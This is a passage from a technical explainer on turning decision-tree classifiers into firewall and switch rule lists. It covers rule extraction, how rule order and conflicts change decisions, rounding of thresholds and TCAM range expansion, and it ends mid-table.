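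The final list usually has far fewer rules than the pruned tree has leaves, but producing it is slow. Wu and colleagues report an experiment in which increasing the data from 10,000 to 100,000 cases raised the time to build the tree from 1.4 to 61 seconds, and the time to produce the rules from 32 to 9,715 seconds, or about 2.7 hours. The experiment used older computers, but the time for the rules still grew about 300-fold, compared with about 44-fold for the tree.

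### What accuracy costs in fidelity

These steps do not ensure that the rules agree with the tree. C4.5rules compares its rules with the labels throughout and does not use the tree's decisions after it has written down the paths.

Hong and colleagues applied Quinlan's 1987 deletion method, and three methods that are more cautious, to the same CART trees. The trees came from eight datasets, which included income, credit and spam records but no network traffic. For each dataset, they averaged the results over 30 random splits into training and test data.

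| Method | Conditions deleted | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Test cases that match conflicting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-class neighbouring leaf | 8.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Exact path comparison | 10.8% | 0 | 0% |
| Deletion within a tolerance | 27.3% | +0.63 | 2.3% |
| Quinlan's deletion | 63.6% | +1.04 | 55.4% |

Quinlan's method deletes almost two-thirds of the conditions and raises accuracy by about one point. But more than half of the test cases then match rules that give different decisions, and in one heart disease dataset all of them do.

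The accuracy gain is a net figure, because the rules correct some errors and introduce others. Precision and recall for each class, which measure false alarms and missed cases, shifted by 5.4 points on average and by 14 points on the credit data. In a firewall, a shift like that could block many more customers or let in many more attacks, even if overall accuracy hardly changes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to C4.5rules, because Hong and colleagues tested only the deletion of conditions. They kept one rule for every leaf and settled conflicts by choosing the rule with the highest training accuracy. C4.5rules then discards rules and ranks the classes to handle such conflicts. But those steps are also designed to produce correct labels, so they don't restore the tree's decisions.

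The tolerance method is Hong and colleagues' own compromise. Every split that changes the class proportions raises the share of harmful examples on one side and lowers it on the other. The method deletes conditions on a path that moved the share away from the leaf's final class, provided the rule's accuracy on the training data changes by no more than a set tolerance. It keeps conditions that only separate leaves of the same class, because these can distinguish more reliable leaves from less reliable ones. The results in the last two columns look good partly because the researchers chose the tolerance for each dataset so that accuracy didn't fall on average and conflicts stayed below 5%.

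The exact methods are fast enough that there is little reason to skip them. For a tree with 128 leaves, the path comparison took 0.17 seconds, the neighbouring-leaf test 0.007 seconds and Quinlan's deletion 18 seconds. The exact methods can remove about a tenth of the conditions without changing the tree's decisions, at least on data like these, but removing many more would change some decisions.

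### PART and rules without a source tree

Frank and Witten object to C4.5rules mainly because it is complex. It generates rules in isolation and then needs a global clean-up to make them work together. Their own algorithm, PART, doesn't need this clean-up. It builds a pruned tree from the training cases, turns the leaf that covers the most cases into a rule, and discards the rest of the tree. It then removes the cases that the rule covers and repeats the process on the remaining cases until none are left.

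Building a whole tree for one rule would be wasteful, so PART builds only part of it. At each split, it expands the branch with the least mixture of classes first. It stops once it has a subtree that pruning can't simplify further, leaving the remaining branches unexplored.

PART builds a tree to avoid what Frank and Witten call hasty generalisation, which can happen when a program prunes each rule without knowing what the later rules will be. In their invented example, adapted here to a traffic filter, a rule with a single condition accepts 35 of the 110 flows held back for pruning, and five of these are harmful, an error rate of 14.3%. Without the condition, the rule accepts all 110 flows, 14 of which are harmful, and the error rate drops to 12.7%. The program therefore deletes the condition and ends up with a filter that accepts everything. If it had kept the condition, it would have found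 two more rules, one of them a drop rule, and the three together would have made only 11 errors. PART avoids this mistake because it prunes a node only after exploring everything below it.

In tests on 34 standard datasets, PART was significantly more accurate than C4.5rules on nine and significantly less accurate on six. Frank and Witten call this very weak evidence in PART's favour. PART produced fewer rules on 18 datasets and more on 16. It is a simpler and faster method, but its rules are not clearly better.

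PART does not help an operator translate an existing tree. It builds a new partial tree for each rule and then discards the tree, so there is no source model to check the rules against. The rules must also stay in order, because PART learns each one only from the cases that earlier rules did not cover.

### Keeping only the best leaves

A more drastic way to shorten a rule set is to write rules only for leaves that look trustworthy, usually because they are nearly pure or contain many training cases. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) select by purity in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*. They start with a neural network that detects attacks, and generate altered versions of attack flows that the network classifies as benign. They then train a decision tree to separate the altered flows from the original attacks, and keep only the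 paths that lead to a benign leaf and pass through a node where more than 90% of the flows are benign. They present the resulting rules as a way to filter out attacks, but didn't test how well they work.

The inputs of an omitted leaf go to the default rule, unless another rule matches them. The omission therefore does no damage if the default rule makes the same decision as the leaf. If it doesn't, every input in the leaf can get the opposite decision. Suppose again that 30% of the training examples in leaf B were harmful, compared with 5% in A and D. A purity threshold of 90% would keep A and D and exclude B. With an accept list that drops traffic by default, the filter would then block all 2,000 flows in leaf B, although most of them are probably harmless.

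Selecting rules by size is better justified. *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts* (Weiss and Hirsh, 2000) shows that rules that correctly classify only a few training examples have a much higher error rate than rules that correctly classify many. Leaf C is the smallest in the filter, with 100 flows. If an operator keeps only leaves with at least 200 flows, the drop list loses rule C, and the default accepts those 100 flows.

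Some of them may well be harmless, because small leaves are unreliable. But a rare attack produces few training examples, so a small leaf may be the only part of the tree that detects it. A minimum size can't distinguish such a leaf from one that CART created to fit a few accidents in the data, so somebody would have to look at the 100 flows.

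## How rule order changes decisions

The five leaf rules work in any order because every flow matches exactly one of them. Shortened rules can overlap, and when overlapping rules have different decisions, the outcome depends on which one the device applies. Most firewalls apply the first rule that matches. This allows shorter rules, because each rule only has to be right about flows that no earlier rule matched, but a rule may become wrong if it is moved to another position in the list.

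### A compact list for the packet filter

Safe deletion has already removed the length test from rule B and the port test from rule D, because earlier rules accept the flows that these tests excluded. With a default of drop for leaves C and E, the accept rules form this list:

```
A: port <= 1023, length <= 512   -> accept
B: port <= 1023, rate <= 20      -> accept
D: rate <= 5                     -> accept
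default                          -> drop
```

The list has five conditions, compared with 12 in the leaf rules. A, B and D can go in any order as long as the default stays last.

Order saves more on the drop side. Drop rules that have to work in any position need two conditions each for C and E. But every flow that reaches the end of this list has a rate of at least 6, because D has accepted all the others. An operator could therefore replace the default with a rule that has a single condition:

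```
rate >= 6   -> drop
```

This doesn't change the decision on any input. An operator might prefer the explicit rule because the log then shows why the device dropped a flow. Rule learners such as PART also tend to produce rules like this. However, the rule is false as a description of the tree, which accepts 900 flows with rates of 6 or more.

### The same rule at the top

If the drop rule moves to the top of the list, it applies to all 1,400 flows with rates of 6 or more. The tree drops 500 of these, in leaves C and E, and accepts the other 900 (600 in leaf A and 300 in leaf B). The move therefore changes 900 of the 10,000 decisions, fidelity falls to 91%, and the filter blocks almost a tenth of the flows that the tree accepts. The port and the length no longer affect the decision, because only flows with rates of 5 or less get past the drop rule, and leaf D accepts all of those.

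Some devices make this change automatically. A product that checks every "deny" rule before any "allow" rule moves the explicit drop rule to the front but leaves a default at the end, so only the list with the default is still exact.

A program that reorders rules for speed could do the same damage. Many firewalls try their rules one after another, so a match near the top saves time. *Online List Access with Precedence Constraints* (2021) describes lists that move frequently used rules forward while keeping any required order between rules.

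Suppose a program ignored those constraints. In normal traffic, a flow passes through 1.65 rules of the filter on average, and the drop rule is the least used of the four. Then an attacker sends 40,000 flows from fast sources to high ports. Each goes through all four rules, which raises the average to 3.53. The drop rule becomes by far the most used. Moving it to the top cuts the average to 1.27 but blocks the 900 legitimate-looking flows.

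An exact alternative is almost as fast. The original rule for leaf E, "port at least 1024, rate at least 6", doesn't overlap with any of the accept rules, so it can go anywhere in the list. With this rule at the top and a default of drop at the end, the average is 1.30 and every decision matches the tree's.

### When two rules may change places

Swapping two adjacent rules changes the decision for an input only if the input matches both rules, the rules have different decisions, and no earlier rule matches it. The swap is therefore safe if the rules have the same decision, if they don't overlap, or if earlier rules already match every input in their overlap. In the last case, deleting one of those earlier rules may make the order matter.

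The drop rule needs three swaps to get from the bottom of the list to the top:

1. It passes D. The rules don't overlap, so nothing changes.
2. It passes B. They overlap on low ports at rates from 6 to 20. A still accepts the short packets, but the 300 flows with long packets change.
3. It passes A. They overlap on short packets to low ports at rates of 6 and above, and 600 flows change.

An optimiser must therefore keep the drop rule after A and B, but it can put D anywhere. Of the 24 possible orders of the four rules, eight satisfy this constraint, and the other 16 all change some decisions.

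### Other ways to settle a conflict

First match is only one convention. *Semantics-Preserving Simplification of Real-World Firewall Rule Sets* (2016) formally models the Linux firewall iptables. In this model, the firewall never revises a decision, but a rule that only writes to the log makes no decision, so the firewall goes on to the next rule.

Under last match, the device goes through the whole list and applies the last rule that matches. OpenBSD's packet filter, pf, works this way, although a rule with the keyword "quick" takes effect immediately. To convert between first and last match, reverse the entire list, including the default:

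```
default                          -> drop
D: rate <= 5                     -> accept
B: port <= 1023, rate <= 20      -> accept
A: port <= 1023, length <= 512   -> accept
```

Reversing the list keeps every decision the same on a last-match device, because the first rule that matches an input in the old list is the last one that matches it in the reversed list. Copying the list without reversing it would make the device drop all 10,000 flows, because the default rule matches everything and comes last.

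Another option is to apply the most specific matching rule. Internet routers do this when they forward a packet along the route with the longest matching address prefix. This works well for prefixes because when two match the same address, one always contains the other. But rules with several fields often overlap without either containing the other, as rule A and the drop rule do. Choosing the matching rule with the most conditions happens to give the right answer for the filter, since A and B have two conditions each and the drop rule has one. However, the number of conditions doesn't reliably show how narrow a rule is.

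A classifier can also combine votes from all the matching rules, as C5.0 does, or the device can rank the rules by action. The table applies each convention to the list that ends in "rate at least 6, drop".

| Convention | Rule that decides | Effect on the 10,000 flows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First match | The earliest match | No change |
| Last match, without reversing the list | The latest match | 900 more drops |
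| Drop before accept | Any matching drop rule | 900 more drops |
| Accept before drop | Any matching accept rule | No change |
| Most specific rule | The match that lies within all other matches | No answer for 900 flows |
| Equal votes | The majority of matches | Ties on 300 to 900 flows |

According to Suricata's configuration guide, Suricata loads rules in file order but processes them by action, in the order pass, drop, reject, alert. Users can change this order. A pass rule ends inspection of the packet. If Suricata is in the path of the traffic and can block it, a drop rule discards the packet and raises an alert. An alert rule lets the packet continue, and several alert rules can fire on the same packet.

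The effect of rule order on a translated tree depends on which class the rules describe. If the drop rules for C and E become alerts, their order doesn't matter. The compact accept list, with A, B and D as pass rules and a final rule that drops everything, also works because Suricata considers pass rules first. A drop list fails if somebody writes its default as a "pass everything" rule, because Suricata would apply that rule first and none of the 500 drops would happen. Pass rules also take precedence over alerts in Cisco's products, according to Cisco's *Intrusion Rule Header Action*.

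Users can set priorities for individual rules, but Suricata's *Rule Processing* lists the priority setting last among its eight criteria for sorting rules, and the action first. The same guide describes a case in which sorting by action keeps a drop rule from blocking a connection. Two pass rules cover ports 80 and 443, but only for packets that arrive before the connection is established. A third rule drops all traffic, but Suricata tests it only on the first packet in each direction. The pass rules take precedence on those first packets, and Suricata doesn't test later packets against the drop rule, so a connection that the operator expected to block goes through.

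Problems like this may be why vendors now also offer to run rules in the order they are listed. Suricata's *Firewall Mode Design* describes an experimental mode in version 8 that evaluates firewall rules in file order and drops traffic by default. Amazon's cloud firewall runs Suricata rules in either action order or strict order, and AWS's *Managing evaluation order for Suricata compatible rules in Amazon Network Firewall* recommends strict order. Strict order is also safer for rules from a tree because it keeps them in the order in which somebody checked them.

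### Four anomalies in a rule list

*Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies* (Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues, 2005) classifies the ways two rules in a first-match list can interfere. The table gives one pair of rules for each of the four main anomalies in that classification.

| Anomaly | Definition | Earlier rule | Later rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shadowing | The earlier rule matches everything that the later one matches, with a different decision | rate ≥ 6 → drop | port ≤ 1023, rate 6 to 20 → accept |
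| Generalization | The later rule matches everything that the earlier one matches, with a different decision | port ≤ 1023, rate 6 to 20 → accept | rate ≥ 6 → drop |
| Correlation | Each rule matches some inputs of the other, neither contains the other, and the decisions differ | port ≤ 1023, length ≤ 512 → accept | rate ≥ 6 → drop |
| Redundancy | Another rule makes the same decision on the same inputs, so removing this one changes nothing | port ≤ 1023, rate ≤ 5 → accept | rate ≤ 5 → accept |

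Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing as a critical error because the later rule never takes effect. They give only a warning for generalization, since operators often use it deliberately to make an exception to a general rule. Correlation also gets a warning, because the order produces a decision that no rule states. They count redundancy as an error because it slows the firewall. In the table's example, the earlier rule is redundant, and an operator can delete it only if no drop rule between the two matches any of its flows. Their fifth anomaly, irrelevance, concerns rules for traffic that never passes through the firewall.

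Their method requires two ranges for the same field to be either separate or nested. Rule B covers rates up to 20 and the drop rule covers rates of 6 and above, so the method first splits rule B into two rules, one for rates up to 5 and one for rates from 6 to 20. That second rule and the drop rule are the pair in the table's generalization row. If the drop rule comes first, the pair is a case of shadowing, which the analysis reports as an error.

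That error concerns the 300 flows in leaf B. For the 600 flows in leaf A, the analysis reports only the correlation between rule A and the drop rule, and it gives the same warning when the order is correct. The method compares the rules only with each other, so it can find pairs whose order matters but can't determine which order is right. Determining the right order requires comparing the whole list with the tree.

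Checking rules in pairs can also miss errors that involve more than two rules. Cuppens, Cuppens-Boulahia and García-Alfaro (2019), in *Misconfiguration Management of Network Security Components*, object that two earlier rules can together shadow a third even if neither does so alone. The objection holds for rules with more than one field, although in their one-field example, splitting the ranges as Al-Shaer and colleagues do should reveal the problem. Suppose somebody adds "port at most 1023, rate at most 5, drop" after the original leaf rules A and B. A already accepts the short packets and B the long ones, so the new rule never applies. Comparing it with A and B separately gives two correlation warnings and no error.

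### From a decision diagram to an ordered list

In *System and method of firewall design utilizing decision diagrams*, Gouda and Liu (2006) generate the rule list from a diagram that can't contain conflicts, instead of looking for errors in a finished list. Each node in a firewall decision diagram tests one field, and each outgoing edge is labeled with the values that follow it. The labels at a node don't overlap, and together they cover every value of the field. No path tests a field twice. Several edges may lead to the same node, unlike in a tree.

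The packet filter's tree already meets this definition. A tree that tests a feature twice on one path doesn't, but a diagram can be built from its leaf rules. The method then has four main steps.

Reduction simplifies the diagram without changing its decisions. It merges nodes with identical contents, joins edges that run between the same two nodes, and removes nodes that have only one outgoing edge. In an example from Jhumka, two nodes are identical and a third leads to "discard" for every value, so reduction cuts six paths to three. In a CART tree, reduction would remove a split whose two leaves both accept but have different class shares.

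**Marking** tags one outgoing edge at each node as "all". The edge keeps its label, so the diagram's decisions don't change, but the rules for that edge will come last and omit its condition.

**Generation** writes one rule per path, taking the marked edge at each node last and adding no condition for it. The rules reproduce the original decisions exactly because earlier rules have already matched every input that belongs to the unmarked edges.

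**Compaction** goes through the list from the bottom and deletes redundant rules. It can delete a rule if a later rule with the same decision matches every input that the earlier rule decides, and no remaining rule between them with a different decision matches any of those inputs.

If every "greater than" branch in the filter's tree has the mark, generation gives five rules:

```
A: port <= 1023, length <= 512   -> accept
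B: port <= 1023, rate <= 20      -> accept
C: port <= 1023                  -> drop
D: rate <= 5                     -> accept
E: everything                    -> drop
```

Compaction deletes rule C. The flows that C decides have rates of 21 or more, so they don't match D, and E drops them anyway. The four remaining rules form the compact list.

Other marks lead to other exact lists. With the mark on every "at most" branch, compaction leaves two drop rules with four conditions in total, followed by a default of accept:

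```
port >= 1024, rate >= 6      -> drop
length >= 513, rate >= 21    -> drop
everything                   -> accept
```

If only the mark at the test "rate at most 5" moves from the "greater than" branch to the "at most" branch, the list becomes A, B, "rate at least 6, drop", and a default of accept. So the rule that blocks 900 flows when it is placed first is a normal result of an exact method.

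The choice of marks matters more when an edge has several ranges of values, because most firewalls accept only one range per field and need a separate rule for each. Gouda (2008), in *CS 386 S Spring 2008 quiz 9&10*, gives an exercise with two fields, x and y, each with values from 0 to 9. The filter drops a packet if x is 2, 3, 6 or 7 and y is 3 or 4, and accepts everything else. The diagram tests x first and tests y only for those four values of x. Without marks, its three paths need nine single-range rules.

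One solution marks the edge that leads from x to the test on y, and the accept edge at y:

```
x in 0-1, 4-5, 8-9          -> accept
y in 3-4                    -> drop
everything                  -> accept
```

The first line splits into three rules, which makes five in total. The other solution marks the accept edge at both nodes:

```
x in 2-3, 6-7; y in 3-4     -> drop
x in 2-3, 6-7               -> accept
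everything                  -> accept
```

This also comes to five rules, but compaction deletes the middle line and leaves three. It can't delete anything from the other solution.

Gouda and Liu's algorithm chooses marks by how many rules they save before compaction. For each edge, it subtracts one from the number of ranges, multiplies the result by the number of rules needed below the edge, and marks the edge with the highest product. At x, the product is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2 for the accept edge and (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 for the edge to y, so the edges tie, although one choice leads to a shorter final list. On numerical features, every edge of a CART tree has a single range, so every product is zero. For a small tree, it may be worth trying several sets of marks and keeping the shortest result.

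The method can also remove the repetition that Pagallo found in trees. Marking every "no" branch in Pagallo's nine-leaf example tree gives nine rules. Compaction deletes six of them, leaving two short drop rules and a default of accept. If the repeated parts of a real CART tree have different thresholds, fewer rules are redundant.

### Rewriting a list into disjoint rules

The opposite approach is to remove all overlaps so that the order no longer matters. Cuppens and colleagues do this by subtracting each rule from every later one. Each later rule then covers only the cases where it determined the outcome, which may split it into several pieces.

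In the compact list, subtracting A from B leaves only long packets, which restores B's length test. Subtracting A and B from D leaves only high ports, which restores D's port test. The default drop rule splits into two rules, one for low-port flows with long packets and rates of 21 or more, and one for high-port flows with rates of 6 or more. The result is the original five leaf rules, with all 12 conditions. Anyone who has the tree can extract these rules directly, but an operator who has only the list needs a method like this.

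Subtraction can make a list much longer. Cuppens and colleagues put the worst case for n rules with p fields at (pⁿ − 1)/(p − 1) rules, which is more than 2.4 million for ten rules with five fields. The worst case is even higher for a device that accepts only single ranges, because removing the middle of a range leaves two ranges. Cuppens and colleagues give an example with two fields in which a single subtraction turns one rule into four.

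Their experiments with simulated rule sets stayed far below the worst case. They explain that in practice only source and destination addresses overlap much, while protocols and ports are usually identical or completely different. This explanation may not apply to rules from a tree, because trees can place thresholds anywhere on any feature.

Making rules disjoint can also shorten the list if some of the original rules were redundant. Cuppens and colleagues give an example with five overlapping rules. Subtracting the overlaps alone produces seven disjoint rules, while also removing the two redundant rules leaves three.

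Most of the time, though, overlap saves space. Liu, Torng and Meiners, in *Firewall Compressor* (2008), illustrate this with one field from 1 to 100 and three decisions. Five disjoint ranges assign decision d1 to values from 41 to 60, d2 to the ranges on either side (21 to 40 and 61 to 80), and d3 to the rest. An ordered list needs only three rules:

```
41-60    -> d1
21-80    -> d2
1-100    -> d3
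```

Their program converts a firewall into a decision diagram and computes a short list of rules from it. With one field, it finds the shortest possible list. With several, it handles the fields one at a time, because the general problem is NP-hard even with two fields and two decisions. On 17 real firewalls, the new lists had on average 52.3% as many rules as the originals. Taken together, the new lists had 69.4% as many rules as all the originals combined, so the larger firewalls evidently shrank less.

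Liu and colleagues don't expect anyone to read the compressed rules. They suggest that operators maintain a firewall they can understand and let the program generate the version that the device runs. For a tree, operators could maintain the leaf rules, where disabling or moving one rule doesn't affect the others, and generate a new compact list after every change.

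## Fitting rules to the fields and numbers of a device

All the rule lists above assume a device that can compare any feature of the tree with any number. Real devices have a fixed set of fields, allow only some comparisons on them, and store numbers in a limited number of bits. The rules have to be rewritten to fit these limits, which can change decisions even if the original rules were exact.

### From a tree to the mmb firewall

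Rossetto describes rewriting a decision tree as rules for mmb (Modular MiddleBox), a tool that filters packets using rules an operator types at a command line. The tree is a scikit-learn model that classifies single packets.

| Feature | Test in the tree | Test in the mmb rules | Agreement with the tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any whole number | A threshold, often with a fraction | The threshold rounded down | Exact |
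| Destination address | Above or below a threshold | Equal to an address from the training data | Exact only on the training data |
| Protocol | Above or below a threshold | TCP or UDP | Deliberate change |
| Ports | A threshold, with all ports from 1024 up counted as 1024 | The same threshold on the real port | Exact |
| Checksum | Zero or not zero | The same | Exact |
| Payload length | A threshold | Thresholds on several header fields | Exact |

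The tree treats an address as a whole number, but mmb can only check whether it equals a given address or belongs to a prefix, a block of addresses that share their first bits. Rossetto lists the addresses in the training data that pass the tree's test and writes one rule for each. An address that never occurred in training matches none of these rules, although the tree would have classified it. This hardly mattered on the test network, which had only two addresses. An exact translation would have been possible, because at most 32 prefixes cover all the addresses below any given threshold.

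The protocol is a number too, 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. No other protocol occurred in the training data, so the tree's threshold falls between them, at 11.5. Rossetto replaces "at most 11" with TCP and "greater than 11" with UDP, and leaves the administrator to permit other protocols by hand. This is probably an improvement, because the tree would treat a ping, which uses protocol 1, as TCP.

A rule with no protocol test becomes two rules, one for TCP and one for UDP, because mmb has separate port fields for each. The thesis twice gives the protocol numbers here as 7 and 16, but the correct numbers are 6 and 17, which it uses a few paragraphs earlier. On a real firewall, mmb would accept rules with the wrong numbers, but they would never match TCP or UDP traffic.

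Rossetto groups the ports before training so that the tree doesn't learn from the random high ports that clients usually send from. After grouping, every useful threshold is below 1024, where a test gives the same result on the real port. Grouping would not change the packet filter's port test at 1023.5.

The translation is harder if the administrator wants to keep one high port separate, such as 8080. Every other high port counts as 1024 in the training data, so a threshold halfway between the two values is 4552. In the tree, "port greater than 4552" matches only port 8080, but a device rule that copies this test literally matches almost 61,000 ports.

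Payload length, the number of bytes after the headers, has no field of its own in mmb. For UDP it is the length field minus 8. For TCP it is

payload length = total length − 4 × (IP header length) − 4 × (TCP header length),

where the packet gives both header lengths in units of four bytes. mmb can't subtract one field from another. But each header length can only be a whole number from 5 to 15, so Rossetto writes a separate rule for each of the 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. "Payload at most 512" becomes "total length at most 552" when both header lengths are 5, and "at most 632" when both are 15.

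This is exact, but it expands the tree's 39 rules to 4,604. Nearly all of them probably come from this one step, since 38 × 121 is 4,598. mmb can handle 100,000 rules without slowing down much.

Rossetto points out that the 1,819 drop rules alone would be enough. That was true of the original rules, which covered every input, but it is no longer quite true after the changes to addresses and protocols. A packet with a new address or another protocol may match neither an accept rule nor a drop rule, and the drop list then accepts it by default. To block other protocols as Rossetto intends, the drop list needs one more rule, "neither TCP nor UDP, drop".

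### Rounding thresholds

CART's thresholds on whole-number features often end in .5, but many devices accept only whole numbers. Rounding down is always exact for such features. If ⌊t⌋ is the largest whole number that does not exceed t, then for every whole number x

x ≤ t exactly when x ≤ ⌊t⌋, and x > t exactly when x > ⌊t⌋,

because no whole number lies between ⌊t⌋ and t. If the device offers "at least" instead of "greater than", the second test becomes x ≥ ⌊t⌋ + 1.

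Ordinary rounding is not safe. Python's *round* function and the numerical library NumPy both round halves to the nearest even number, which moves two of the packet filter's four thresholds:

| Threshold in the tree | Rounded down | Halves rounded to even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Port 1023.5 | 1023 | 1024 |
| Length 512.5 | 512 | 512 |
| Rate 20.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Rate 5.5 | 5 | 6 |

The filter now accepts traffic to high ports at a rate of exactly 6, which the tree drops. It also treats port 1024 as a low port, so it lets a fast source send short packets there, which the tree also drops. Both errors are easy to miss in testing, because they don't show up if somebody checks only the length threshold or the rate threshold for low ports.

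The Python package imodels, which fits rule-based models, has a function that extracts rules from a scikit-learn tree. The function's *round_thresholds* option, which is on by default, rounds to five decimal places rather than to whole numbers, so it leaves 1023.5 and 5.5 unchanged. The rounding can make a rule wrong when a feature has very small values. If the tree tests whether the gap between two packets is at most 0.000004 seconds, the rounded threshold is 0, and the rule matches only packets with no measurable gap.

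Rounding down is also wrong when the feature can have a fraction. Suppose the rate were an average, and the device kept only its whole part. The tree drops a high-port flow with an average of 5.7, which is above 5.5. The device stores 5, compares it with a threshold of 5, and accepts the flow. The simplest solution is, before growing the tree, to round the training data exactly as the device will.

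### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, with about 16 significant digits in 64 bits and about seven in 32 bits. Converting a model from one format to the other changes its inputs very slightly. This has little effect on a model whose output varies smoothly, but a tree's output is constant within each leaf's box and jumps at the edge. A difference in the eighth digit can therefore move an input across a nearby edge and give it the output of another leaf.

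ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* demonstrates this with an example that it describes as built to fail. ONNX is a file format for moving trained models between programs. The example program creates 10,000 artificial cases with ten features each, multiplies the features by powers of two, and truncates them to whole numbers. It then rescales the features and trains a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class. After conversion to 32-bit ONNX, the tree's predictions differed from the original's by up to 191.14.

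Converting to 32 bits after the rescaling in the scikit-learn model didn't help, because the ONNX version still rescaled in 32 bits. Once both versions rescaled in 64 bits and converted to 32 bits just before the tree, the largest difference fell to about 0.00002. The demonstration reports only the largest difference, so it doesn't show how often the predictions diverge.

Whole-number features make the problem more likely. If the neighbouring training values are 4 and 6, CART puts the threshold at exactly 5, so a new input with the value 5 lies on the threshold. After rescaling, the last digit determines which branch the input takes. In a filter, taking the wrong branch could turn an accept into a drop.

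Number formats can differ even within one program. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) reports that scikit-learn's trees compare 32-bit features with 64-bit thresholds, whereas ONNX compares only numbers of the same type. The converter therefore had to adjust the thresholds to reproduce scikit-learn's behaviour. By the same argument as for whole numbers, rounding each threshold down to the nearest number that 32 bits can represent reproduces it exactly.

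The 32-bit features also affect trees that treat addresses as numbers. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, but an address has 32, so scikit-learn rounds addresses in the upper half of the range to a multiple of 256. For example, it rounds 192.168.57.100 to 192.168.57.0. If the tree's threshold is exactly 192.168.57.0, the tree puts this address on the "at most" side, but a firewall that compares the full address puts it and more than a hundred of its neighbours on the other side.

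### Ranges in hardware tables

Fast switches and routers often keep their rules in a TCAM (ternary content-addressable memory), which compares a packet with every entry at once and returns the first match. Each entry is a string of 0s, 1s and asterisks, where an asterisk matches either digit. A string whose asterisks all come at the end is a prefix, and it covers a block of consecutive numbers whose size is a power of two.

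Most ranges need several prefixes. The conversion method in *Enhancements to P4TG* (2025) starts at the bottom of the range and takes the largest block that begins there and fits into the range. It then repeats this from the next uncovered number. The range 4 to 7 is a single block, 01\*\*, while 3 to 8 needs three: 0011, 01\*\* and 1000. Ports 1024 to 65535 need six:

```
000001**********    1024-2047
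00001***********    2048-4095
0001************    4096-8191
001*************    8192-16383
01**************   16384-32767
1***************   32768-65535
```

The worst range for a 16-bit field is 1 to 65534. It splits into 15 blocks that double in size from 1 to 16,384 and 15 more that shrink back to 1, and each block needs its own prefix, which makes 30. A rule with this range for both the source and the destination port needs 30 × 30 = 900 table entries, one for each combination of prefixes.

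If all three of the packet filter's features are 16-bit fields, its five leaf rules expand like this:

| Rule | Prefixes for port | Prefixes for length | Prefixes for rate | Entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | – | 2 |
| B | 1 | 15 | 3 | 45 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 14 | 210 |
| D | 6 | – | 2 | 12 |
| E | 6 | – | 14 | 84 |

The five rules take 353 entries in total. The compact accept list needs only eight: two for A, three for B, two for D and one for the default. It avoids every "at least" condition, and those conditions take the most entries here. Using rule order to shorten a list therefore reduces the number of TCAM entries far more than it reduces the number of rules.

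The expansion is exact, but it gives operators a reason to move thresholds. Lengths from 513 up need 15 prefixes and lengths from 512 up need seven, so moving the boundary by one byte would cut the table from 353 entries to 216. The filter would then drop 512-byte packets to low ports from sources with rates of 21 or more, and no other decisions would change.

Some hardware can match ranges directly. According to *Enhancements to P4TG*, Intel's Tofino switch can do this for fields of up to 20 bits, which is enough for port numbers but not for 32-bit time measurements.

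A two-step lookup also avoids most of the expansion without changing any decision. A small table for each feature first converts its value into a short code. For the rate, the code could be 00 for values up to 5, 01 for 6 to 20, and 11 for anything higher. "At most 20" is then 0\* and "at least 6" is \*1, so each leaf needs a single entry. For the packet filter, this takes 11 entries in the feature tables and five for the leaves.

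### What trees lose in switches and network cards

The owner of a programmable switch can define how its hardware processes packets, so a decision tree can classify traffic there at full speed. However, *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (2025) reports that such switches have no built-in division or floating-point operations, and that some have only tens of megabytes of memory. Researchers usually respond by training a smaller tree, which reduces accuracy even before the tree is translated into rules.

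Akem and Zilberman, in *Real-Time Intrusion Detection for IoMT with In-Network Inference on SmartNICs*, put a tree on a programmable network card to protect medical devices. They break each feature into its binary digits and train the tree on those, so that every leaf becomes exactly one table entry. On one dataset they reduced 16 features to six and limited the tree to 448 leaves. They measured performance by the F1 score,

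F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Averaged over both classes in proportion to their size, it was 0.9788 for an unrestricted tree and 0.9736 for the tree on the card. The loss is small, but this says little about fidelity to the unrestricted tree, since the two may make different mistakes.

In *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification*, Zhu, Chen and Kim (2025) measured how well predictions from Tofino switches agreed with those from a server. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table covers their five tasks with a single decision tree. ACORN is their own system.

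| System | Most features it could hold | Kappa, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leo | 10 | 0.999 to 1.0 |
| ACORN | 46 | 0.993 to 1.0 |
| SwitchTree | 16 | 0.764 to 0.996 |
| DINC | 40 | 0.546 to 0.995 |

DINC gives each feature a code and lists every combination of codes in one table, which grows very quickly as the tree gets deeper or uses more features. This growth forces DINC to use a model too simple for datasets with several small classes. ACORN handles one level of the tree at a time. The packet carries a string of bits that records each branch taken so far, and the next table reads that string. This allows a tree to have 32 levels or more.

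Accuracy can still be lost when kappa is nearly 1. On an intrusion detection task, Leo and ACORN both agreed almost perfectly with their server models, yet their accuracies were 80.8% and 82.3%. Those models evidently differed, and Leo's could use only ten features. DINC agreed least with its reference, with a kappa of only 0.795, but had the highest accuracy on the task, 85.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the switch added integers incorrectly in another type of model. Intel confirmed that the cause was a bug in its compiler, which no inspection of rules would reveal.

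The losses are much larger when the tree needs features of a whole flow, such as a rate or an average, because the switch has to store them separately for every flow. *SpliDT* (Parvez, Zulfiqar and colleagues, 2025) found that trees restricted to single-packet features had F1 scores of at most 0.41, 0.56 and 0.59 on three datasets, little more than half the scores of models with all the features. But a Tofino switch that stores four features per flow has room for about 100,000 flows at a time, and one that stores six has room for 65,000.

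Their own system, SpliDT, divides the tree into parts that run one after another on successive groups of packets. Each part stores only the features that it needs and then frees the memory for the next. The table gives F1 scores on an intrusion detection dataset, in comparison with two earlier systems:

| Flows at a time | NetBeacon | Leo | SpliDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
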